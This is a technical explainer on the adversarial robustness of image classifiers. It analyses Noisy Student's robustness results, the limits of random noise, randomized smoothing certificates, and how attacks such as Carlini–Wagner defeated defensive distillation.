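Xie and colleagues used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. They added a still larger member, L2, which has 480 million parameters against B7's 66 million. Their unlabelled images came from JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures. JFT has labels of its own, which they ignored, and many of its pictures show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class. Their procedure had six steps:

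1. Train an EfficientNet-B7 on the labelled ImageNet photographs. This network is the first teacher.
2. Remove ImageNet's validation images from JFT. Run a small B0 network over the rest and keep the images to whose likeliest class it gives a probability above 0.3.
3. Balance the classes. For each of the 1,000 classes, keep the 130,000 images with the highest confidence. If a class has fewer, repeat some at random until it has 130,000. This leaves 130 million images, of which 81 million are distinct.
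4. Run the teacher on these images with no noise and record its probability vectors as soft pseudo-labels.
5. Train an EfficientNet-L2 student on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with noise.
6. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 4.

The student is trained with three kinds of random noise. RandAugment changes each image by applying two randomly chosen operations, such as a shift or a change of brightness. The other two change the network. Dropout sets a random half of the values entering the final layer to zero, and stochastic depth skips whole layers at random, up to 20% of the time for the last one.

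Xie and colleagues give two reasons why the noise should help. First, the teacher labels the plain image and the student must reach the same answer from a distorted one, so the student learns to ignore the distortion. Second, the teacher labels images with dropout and stochastic depth switched off, which makes it behave like an average of many smaller networks. The student trains with parts of itself missing, so it copies a stronger model. Both reasons concern typical random changes, and training on those gives the student no practice on the worst change an attacker could find.

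Three rounds of training gave students with 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The third round also used 28 unlabelled images per labelled one instead of 14, so the last 0.3 points may not come from the better teacher. An L2 network trained on ImageNet alone has 85.5% accuracy, so the whole method added 2.9 points.

In a smaller experiment, noise accounted for about 0.8 of the 1.1 percentage points that Noisy Student added to accuracy. With an EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student, accuracy was 84.0% on labelled images alone and 85.1% with Noisy Student. It fell to 84.6% when Xie and colleagues stopped augmenting the unlabelled images, and to 84.3% when they removed all noise from them. Adding noise to the teacher while it produced the labels also lowered accuracy, to 84.4%. The experiment measured only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the noise contributes to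 the larger gains on the robustness test sets.

### ImageNet-A, -C and -P

Xie and colleagues tested their best student on three sets of difficult images:

- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real photographs that are hard for existing classifiers. As *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) explains, the selection of images is adversarial, but the images themselves are unmodified. In one of them, a dragonfly sits near a dark lotus leaf and the plain L2 network answers "bullfrog".
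- ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs with common corruptions such as blur, fog and snow. Its usual score, the mean corruption error, compares a network's error rate on each corruption with that of AlexNet, a much older network, and averages the results. A score of 100 would mean as many errors as AlexNet.
- ImageNet-P contains sequences in which an image changes step by step, for example by rotating or growing. The mean flip rate measures how often the predicted class changes along the way, again relative to AlexNet.

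| Test | EfficientNet-L2 | With Noisy Student | Reduction in errors or flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% | 20% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% | 68% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | 42.5 | 28.3 | 33% |
| ImageNet-P, mean flip rate | 23.7 | 12.2 | 49% |

The reductions on all three sets are larger than the reduction on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the student gained more than its higher clean accuracy would suggest. The best earlier results were 61.0% on ImageNet-A, 45.7 on ImageNet-C and 27.8 on ImageNet-P, all from a network trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram pictures. That network's ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores are for images 224 pixels wide, while the table uses 299. At 224 pixels, the student scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C and 14.2 on ImageNet-P, so image size explains little of the student's lead.

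RandAugment includes changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, which overlap with some corruptions in ImageNet-C. Xie and colleagues describe the overlap as small, but acknowledge that it might have helped. It can't explain the gains on ImageNet-A, whose images are unaltered. The 81 million extra photographs are a more likely cause of those gains.

The images in these sets were the same for every network, and nobody searched for fog or a rotation that would make this particular student fail. The scores are averages over changes chosen in advance, so they are weak evidence of how the student handles the worst change within a budget.

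### Noisy Student under attack

Xie and colleagues also attacked L2 networks trained with and without Noisy Student. Under FGSM at $\epsilon = 2$, accuracy was 11 points higher with Noisy Student, and the gap grew at larger budgets. Under ten-step PGD at $\epsilon = 16$, accuracy was 1.1% without Noisy Student and 4.4% with it. These budgets appear to be in pixel levels on the 0–255 scale. If so, $\epsilon = 2$ is half the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and $\epsilon = 16$ is four times that budget.

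Accuracy under the PGD attack rose fourfold, but the student still got 95.6% of the images wrong. It made about 3% fewer errors than the plain network, compared with 33% fewer on ImageNet-C. The attack was short, at ten steps, and a longer one might have reduced the 4.4% accuracy further.

The student's growing lead under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness. If the lead was still at least 11 points at $\epsilon = 16$, the student kept at least 11% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 4.4% under PGD at the same budget. More than half of its apparent robustness would then come from FGSM's single long step missing adversarial examples that PGD could find in ten steps. However, $\epsilon = 16$ is a harsh test, and an improvement too small to matter there might be larger at 4/255, where Xie and colleagues report no PGD figure.

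Their networks took 800×800-pixel images, and vulnerability to attack can increase with the number of input values, so they warn against comparing their results directly with earlier work. The comparison between the two L2 networks doesn't have this problem.

An adversarially trained EfficientNet-L1, a smaller network from the same family as Noisy Student's, has a reported robust accuracy of 58.6% on ImageNet. That figure probably refers to the usual attack budget of 4/255, which is a quarter of the budget in Noisy Student's PGD test. The difference between 58.6% and Noisy Student's 4.4% therefore doesn't measure how much better adversarial training is.

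A fairer comparison comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which tested many published networks on the same corruptions and PGD attacks. Four of them are EfficientNet-B5 networks that differ in their training:

| Training of EfficientNet-B5 | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under corruptions | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
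| Plain version | 83.1% | 60.3% | 35.2% |
| RandAugment | 83.5% | 63.4% | 34.4% |
| AutoAugment | 83.6% | 62.3% | 32.4% |
| AutoAugment and adversarial examples | 84.3% | 67.8% | 50.2% |

RandAugment, the image noise that Noisy Student uses, raised accuracy under corruptions by about three points and slightly lowered accuracy under PGD. AutoAugment, another set of image operations, had a similar effect. Accuracy under PGD rose only for the network that also trained on adversarial examples. That network used the method from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, which mixes clean images with PGD examples at budgets of 1 to 4 levels. Even the plain network had 35.2% accuracy under PGD, so the average must include some mild attacks, and 50.2% is not an estimate of robust accuracy at 4/255.

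Network size made little difference either. Among the AutoAugment networks from B3 to B6, average accuracy under PGD stayed between 31.8% and 34.3%. This is relevant to Noisy Student, whose student is much larger than its first teacher, but the comparison includes no network close to L2's size.

None of these B5 networks learned from a teacher. The same study lists the L2 Noisy Student network with an ImageNet accuracy of 88.3%, but gives no PGD result for it. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 network designs and more than ten training techniques under attack. The techniques include distillation, dropout and data augmentation, but not Noisy Student. Xie and colleagues released their networks, but there appears to be no published independent attack on them. The evidence on Noisy Student's adversarial robustness therefore comes from its developers' own FGSM and PGD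 tests.

### Separating the extra images from the noise

Noisy Student adds extra images and random noise at the same time. Carmon and colleagues trained a student with an ordinary loss on 500,000 extra CIFAR-10 images, using the usual random crops and flips but no added noise, so its results show the effect of the extra images almost alone. The student reached 96.4% clean accuracy, only 0.4 points above its teacher's, and 0% robust accuracy.

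This student had more than ten times as many training images as its teacher and was still wrong on every test image under attack. So more images and mostly correct labels are not enough to make a classifier robust. The experiment doesn't test Noisy Student itself, because it leaves out the strong noise and uses a much smaller network.

Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with a method that used random Gaussian noise but no extra images, which makes it nearly the opposite test. Its robust accuracy was 0.15%. Neither random noise nor extra images alone protected a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Combining them might work better, but Noisy Student uses both, and its 4.4% accuracy under PGD is little evidence that the combination helps.

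### Why random noise misses adversarial examples

As noted earlier, random pixel changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes add up. A linear classifier for images with many pixels shows how this affects training and testing with noise. Suppose an image $x$ has $d$ pixel values and the classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$, where every weight is either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, so the weight vector $w$ has length 1. The classifier predicts class A when the score is positive.

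Now change every pixel value by $\epsilon$, up or down. If the signs are random, the score shifts by a sum of $d$ independent terms, each equal to $+\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ or $-\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. The sum has mean zero and variance

$$d \cdot \frac{\epsilon^2}{d} = \epsilon^2,$$

so a typical shift is about $\epsilon$, however many pixels there are. An attacker instead picks each sign to push the score down, and the terms add up to

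$$d \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The attacker's shift is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as a typical random one. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1,390 for an 800×800 colour image, which has 1.92 million values.

For a CIFAR-10 image with a score of 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a random perturbation would have to shift the score by 16 times the typical amount to change the answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability of this is below $10^{-55}$. An attacker needs to change each pixel by only $0.5/55.4 = 0.009$, or 2.3/255, which is less than a third of the budget. Testing this classifier on random perturbations would almost certainly not reveal its vulnerability to such an attack.

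Training on random perturbations has the same weakness. Once the score on an image reaches about 0.1, three times the typical random shift, noise of this size almost never changes the answer, so training does little to raise the score further. To withstand an attacker with the same budget, the score would have to exceed $0.031 \times 55.4 = 1.74$.

RandAugment differs from this kind of noise because it changes the whole image in a coordinated way. A shift or a change of contrast can move pixel values by far more than 8/255, but only in a small number of patterns. A student that has learned to ignore those patterns has not learned to ignore changes in most of the other directions in the 1.92-million-dimensional input space. This fits the B5 results above, where augmentation helped against corruptions but not against PGD.

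The factor of 1,390 compares the effects of two perturbations on the same classifier, so it doesn't show that an 800×800 image is 25 times easier to attack than a CIFAR-10 image. A larger image also has more pixels that carry evidence for the right class, so its unperturbed score can be larger. Real networks aren't linear, and their weights vary in size. The calculation shows why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, but we can't use it to predict how robust a particular network is.

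### When noise does give a guarantee

Random noise helps against an attacker when it is large enough. In the linear example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel shifts the score by about $\sigma$, while an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget $r$ can shift it by at most $r$. If $\sigma$ is about as large as $r$, a classifier that usually withstands the noise has a good chance of withstanding the attacker. The noise vector is then much longer than the attack vector. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has an $\ell_2$ length of about 13.9.

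Randomized smoothing turns this idea into a proof. It takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, that answers with the class $f$ predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the most frequent class. If $p$ is above one half, the answer of $g$ cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

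$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. The argument has four steps:

1. Consider the set of all images that $f$ assigns to class A. A noisy copy of $x$ lands in this set with probability $p$.
2. An attacker moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x + \delta$, which changes the probability of landing in the set.
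3. Among all sets with probability $p$ at $x$, the one that loses the most probability has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that set, the probability falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
4. This value stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Class A therefore keeps its majority for any classifier $f$, however irregular its real boundary is.

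The linear classifier above is this worst case. If its score on an input is $m$, it classifies a noisy copy correctly with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, and the formula gives $R = m$, the true distance to the boundary.

A guarantee in the $\ell_2$ norm also implies one in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the whole change has an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the $\ell_2$ radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$ is a safe $\ell_\infty$ budget. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, this gives:

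| Probability $p$ of the top class | $\ell_2$ radius | Implied $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.8/255 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.5/255 |
| 0.96 | 0.435 | 2.0/255 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 0.9993 | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so experimenters estimate it by sampling. Carmon and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the most likely class, then 10,000 more to find a lower bound on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. For a guarantee at 2/255, the network must classify about 9,650 of the 10,000 copies correctly. Even if it assigns all 10,000 to the same class, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.9993 (the last row of the table). With these settings, the method can't certify any image at the usual budget of 8/255, however good the network is.

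The votes also take a lot of computation. Certifying one network on CIFAR-10 took 19 hours on two graphics processors. The guarantee applies to $g$, the classifier that takes the vote, but not to $f$ when it is deployed alone and run once per image.

The network must also have seen such noise in training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothed CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without noisy images, using Laplace noise and the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. At an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5, an established smoothing method certified 55.7% of images with noisy training and 10.6% without it. A classifier that always gave the same answer would get about 10%, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. A network trained without noise can't recognise images this noisy, so its votes are useless.

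High resolution makes the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee harder to reach. For 800×800 images, a guarantee against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of about 21.7. Even with $p = 0.96$, this radius requires noise with $\sigma = 12.5$, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. A network could reduce the noise to 0.5 by averaging over blocks of 25×25 pixels, but this would leave a picture of only 32×32 pixels. Smoothing therefore offers no easy way to give a network like the L2 student a useful $\ell_\infty$ guarantee at full resolution.

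### Self-training with a guarantee

Carmon and colleagues combined smoothing with self-training in a method they call stability-based robust self-training. It follows the same steps as their robust self-training with TRADES, but the student's loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y|x) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big),$$

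with $\beta = 6$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. This is the TRADES loss with an average over large random noise in place of the maximum over small perturbations. The student learns to give the same probabilities for an image and its noisy copies. At test time, it classifies by vote.

Each training step takes little computation because there is no attack to run. The student took 156,000 steps in 40 hours on two graphics processors. Adversarial robust self-training of the same network took 39,000 steps in 28 hours on four processors, so each step used more than five times as much computation.

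Carmon and colleagues compared the student with a classifier trained the same way on the labelled images alone. They also included published results for two other kinds of certified defence. The first, from Wong and colleagues, trains a single network or a cascade of several against a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The second, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget.

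| Method on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability-based robust self-training | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Same method without extra images | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0% | 70.2% |

The extra images added 5.2 points of certified accuracy and 2.8 points of clean accuracy. Certified accuracy varied by about half a point in either direction over three training runs, so the gain is probably not due to chance. Training longer on the labelled images alone didn't help. The cascade matched the student's certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 16 points lower.

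Barring a sampling error, no future attack within 2/255 can reduce these certified figures. However, this budget is only a quarter of the usual 8/255, and the student trained with noise had almost 16 points less clean accuracy than the one trained on the same images without noise.

This result does not contradict the 0.15% that Zhang and colleagues measured for a network trained with a similar penalty, because the two results apply to different conditions. Carmon and colleagues' guarantee holds at 2/255 for a classifier that takes the vote. Zhang and colleagues attacked at 8/255, and their network classified each image once, without a vote.

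SVHN is a cleaner test of pseudo-labels because its extra images have true labels, so Carmon and colleagues could train with or without them. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.435, certified accuracy was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with the true labels. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the images themselves, and wrong pseudo-labels lowered certified accuracy by only 0.3 points.

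How the noise enters the loss also matters. The simplest approach, which Cohen and colleagues used, adds noise to the training images and otherwise trains as usual. When Carmon and colleagues replaced this with the penalty above, which encourages consistent probabilities, on a ResNet-110 network without extra images, clean accuracy fell by about 3 points and certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 rose by 13. On a larger network, the penalty did better than plain noisy training at radii above 0.25 but worse at smaller radii.

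Strong augmentation did not substitute for extra images. Carmon and colleagues added AutoAugment and Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, to stability training on the labelled set. Certified accuracy barely changed, although both techniques clearly improve clean accuracy in ordinary training.

Irrelevant images can even reduce robustness. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of the 500,000 extra images with random pictures that rarely show a CIFAR-10 object. When 20% or fewer of the extra images were relevant, stability training gave lower certified accuracy than using no extra images. When half were relevant, it still gave a noticeable gain. Noisy Student's filtering of JFT may matter for the same reason, though Xie and colleagues chose it to improve clean accuracy.

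### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use other norms and radii, so it is hard to tell how far certified accuracy has risen since Carmon and colleagues' 63.8%. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions as well as their weights. The best one on CIFAR-10, PoolKANNeXt, has 80.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, which looks much better than Carmon and colleagues' result.

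But that radius is in the $\ell_2$ norm, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius 55 times as large. Even at the largest radius the benchmark lists, 8/255, an attacker who changes every pixel value equally can move each one by only 0.14 of an intensity level. PoolKANNeXt still has 79.8% certified accuracy there, barely less than at 2/255. Accuracy at such small radii mostly measures whether the network recognises images under noise, and gives little information about its robustness to the larger perturbations that attackers usually use.

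*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces the sampling that smoothing needs by calculating how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It compares its certified accuracy with that of earlier methods using $\ell_1$ radii, so it doesn't update the 63.8% figure either.

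Choosing $\sigma$ is still difficult. Small noise caps the radius, as the table of probabilities shows, while large noise hides details that the classifier needs. A single $\sigma$ is therefore a compromise between images that could support a large radius and images that are recognisable only under light noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid this compromise by no longer using the same noise level for all images.

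## Why did defensive distillation fail?

Defensive distillation failed because it shrank the gradients that attackers relied on without moving the network's decision boundary much further from the images. Attacks that followed those gradients stopped working, so the network looked robust. Adversarial examples still existed, and within about a year of the proposal, attackers found them by computing the gradients differently.

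### The proposal

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, published a method they had first circulated in 2015. It has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled images at a high softmax temperature $T$, for example 100.
2. Run the teacher on the same images at temperature $T$ and record its probability vectors.
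3. Train a student on these soft labels, also at temperature $T$. The student has the same architecture as the teacher.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

The method needs no extra images and no adversarial examples, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to make the student's output change more smoothly around each training image. A hard label pushes the probability of every other class towards zero, even if the image has features of two classes. If the teacher instead gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", a student trained on that soft label learns that the two digits look alike and is less likely to overfit that image.

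They also had a mathematical argument. The gradient of a class probability $p_i$ with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{1}{T}\, p_i \Big(\nabla_x z_i - \sum_l p_l\, \nabla_x z_l\Big),$$

so for fixed logits $z$, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to every pixel. At deployment $T$ is 1 and the factor $1/T$ disappears. Papernot and colleagues believed that the weights would keep the low sensitivity they had acquired in training, but said that this needed further analysis. The weak point is the assumption of fixed logits, because a network in training is free to make its logits larger.

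They also point out that the student's loss is lowest when its outputs match the teacher's exactly, and the teacher is an undefended network. Any gain in robustness would therefore have to come from differences between the student's outputs and the teacher's.

### The first results

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels whose change would most raise the output for a chosen wrong class relative to the others, and sets them to an extreme value. They limited it to changing 112 input values, which is 14.3% of the values in an MNIST digit or 3.6% of those in a CIFAR-10 image.

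"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested each network with 900 attacks, which tried to get each of 100 test images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. On MNIST, distillation at $T = 100$ cut the success rate from 95.89% (863 attacks) to 0.45% (4 attacks). On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The often-quoted drop from 95% to 0.5% is therefore a result for MNIST under a single attack. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points on either dataset.

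Two further measurements seemed to confirm that the student was smoother. At $T = 100$, the average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. On MNIST, the average share of pixels that JSMA had to change rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at $T = 20$. But 13.79% is 108 pixels, almost exactly the most the attack was allowed to change, so this average may mostly reflect attacks that reached the limit without succeeding.

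Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks, including FGSM, might still work. They also argued that an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

### What happened inside the network

Training at $T = 100$ divides the logits by 100 before the softmax. To give the right class a high probability anyway, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits in place.

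Suppose that in training, after the logits are divided by $T$, the correct class leads another class by 5. The table shows how that lead changes at deployment, along with the JSMA success rates on MNIST from the original experiments. Some of the rates are taken from the account in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

| Training temperature | Logit gap at deployment | Probability of the other class | JSMA success on MNIST |
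|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 5 | 25 | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | 24% |
| 20 | 100 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | 1.3% |
| 100 | 500 | $7 \times 10^{-218}$ | 0.5% |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so at $T = 100$ the computer rounds the other class's probability to exactly zero. The right class then has a probability of exactly 1, a state called softmax saturation. This makes the cross-entropy gradient zero (see the section on testing), so FGSM and PGD have no gradient direction to follow.

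Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, so their gradients below $10^{-40}$ were at or near the smallest values that format can represent. Their confidence figures also suggest saturation. At $T = 20$, the CIFAR-10 student classified 81.39% of test images correctly, and its average confidence was 81.06%, counting wrong answers as zero. Its confidence on the correctly classified images therefore averaged 99.6%.

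Changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted class, so the student has the same adversarial examples at $T = 1$ as at $T = 100$. At $T = 100$ its gradients are of normal size, so an attacker can use them to find adversarial examples and then use those against the deployed network.

Saturation may also explain the result of a control experiment that Papernot and colleagues took as support for distillation. They trained an MNIST network on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the teacher's information about similar classes made distillation effective. But labels of 0.9 and 0.01 require a logit gap of only $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$. If this network was trained at the ordinary temperature, as seems likely, its softmax would not have saturated, leaving JSMA with usable gradients.

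### The 2016 note

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with small changes to the JSMA attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016). They reproduced the distilled MNIST network at $T = 100$ and found that the absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an undistilled network. This is close to the hundredfold increase expected at this temperature.

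The main change to the attack was to divide the logits by $T$ before taking derivatives, which restored the gradients. The modified attack also scored each pixel by a difference instead of a product, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. It made the network assign 96.4% of the images to a chosen wrong class by changing 36 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures tested between 1 and 100.

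On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The attack was more effective on the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner had adapted it to distilled networks, so they conclude only that distillation made the network no more secure.

JSMA has two versions, and saturation explains the failure of only one. Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled networks with a version that uses the softmax outputs, which saturate. Their original version uses the logits, which don't saturate, yet it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner observe that this version gives equal weight to changes in every logit, so it may reject a useful pixel because the pixel also raises the score of a very unlikely class from −40 to −20, which has no practical effect on the output. They argue that larger logits make this problem worse. That can't be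 the full explanation, since multiplying every logit by 100 would leave the ranking of the pixels unchanged. Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The note covered one dataset and one kind of perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which reached its final form in 2017, replaced the patched JSMA with a new attack. For a target class $t$, it looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

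$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The first term keeps the perturbation small. With $\kappa = 0$, the function $f$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target, and reaches zero when the target catches up.

$f$ can't saturate because it uses logits. The cat photograph from the first section has logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for lorry, so $f = 4$ when the target is "dog". If all the logits grow a hundredfold, $f$ becomes 400 and its gradient also grows a hundredfold. Dividing the constant $c$ by 100 then gives exactly the same problem.

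The constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack weighs success against keeping the perturbation small. On an ordinary MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works for each image.

They chose this $f$ after comparing seven candidates, and found that cross-entropy worked poorly even on undistilled networks. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is about 500,000 times too large by the end, and the search overshoots.

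The formula above is for the $\ell_2$ norm. Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks from it:

- The $\ell_0$ norm counts the pixels that change. The attack runs the $\ell_2$ version, finds the pixel that contributes least to the result, and restores and freezes it. It repeats this until it can no longer reach the target class with the pixels that are left.
- For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, minimising the largest change directly works badly, because the gradient acts on one pixel at a time. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$, and lowers $\tau$ by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it.

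All three attacks reached the target class on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the average size of the perturbation for a randomly chosen target class, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and norm | Undistilled | Distilled at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_0$ | 16 pixels | 19 pixels |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_0$ | 13 pixels | 15 pixels |
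| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and perturbation size. It is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations grew by about 80%. But the average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.023, or about 5.9/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255 even though the attack had to reach one particular wrong class.

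*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) checked these distances without gradients. It introduced the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the decision boundary and towards the original image. FGSM found no adversarial examples on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its perturbations were longer on distilled networks than on undistilled ones, by about 8% for MNIST and about 50% for CIFAR-10. The median CIFAR-10 perturbation on the distilled network had an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.20, well below RobustBench's budget of 0.5.

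Results from two very different attacks show that the boundary barely moved on MNIST and moved somewhat on CIFAR-10. Each study attacked only one distilled CIFAR-10 network, so the gain there could be a small but real effect of soft labels or chance variation in training.

### The high-confidence transfer test

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an undistilled MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. The parameter $\kappa$ in their formula sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit in the first network. With $\kappa = 0$, the search can stop just across the first network's decision boundary, where the image may still be on the correct side of the second network's slightly different boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, the image lies further past the first boundary and is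 more likely to be past the second as well.

The share of adversarial examples that transferred between two undistilled networks, each trained on half the data, rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the target was a distilled network, the share also reached 100%, but only at $\kappa = 40$.

This result shows that the distilled network misclassifies images that an attacker can make without access to it. It is weaker evidence of how small the perturbations can be, because a higher $\kappa$ generally requires a larger change to the image. The distilled network needed a higher $\kappa$, which is consistent with its decision boundary being slightly farther from the images. Carlini and Wagner recommend this test for any new defence because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

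*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot also co-wrote, reached a similar result using surrogates, which were ordinary networks trained on the predictions of distilled MNIST networks. FGSM failed directly against networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, but FGSM examples made on the surrogates fooled all three. The paper used the term "gradient masking" for defences that deprive the attacker of useful gradients.

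### The defenders' replies

In the same month as Carlini and Wagner's note, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported new results in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, which doesn't mention the note. FGSM's success rate on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$ fell from 88.03% without distillation to less than 1.5% at $T = 100$. A saturated softmax would produce this drop whether or not the network was robust, so the drop doesn't rebut the note.

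Dividing the logits by $T$ should have restored FGSM's gradients, but when Carlini and Wagner tried this, the attack still failed on distilled networks. They say they can't explain why. Saturation is therefore not the only obstacle for FGSM, although a single-step attack can fail for many reasons, and stronger attacks succeeded on every image.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method. It attributes this to gradient masking, meaning that the defence destroyed the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need but did not reduce the model's errors. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the revised version adds a measure of uncertainty about each input and an extra "outlier" class. The defence now succeeds if the network either classifies an adversarial example correctly or puts it in the outlier class.

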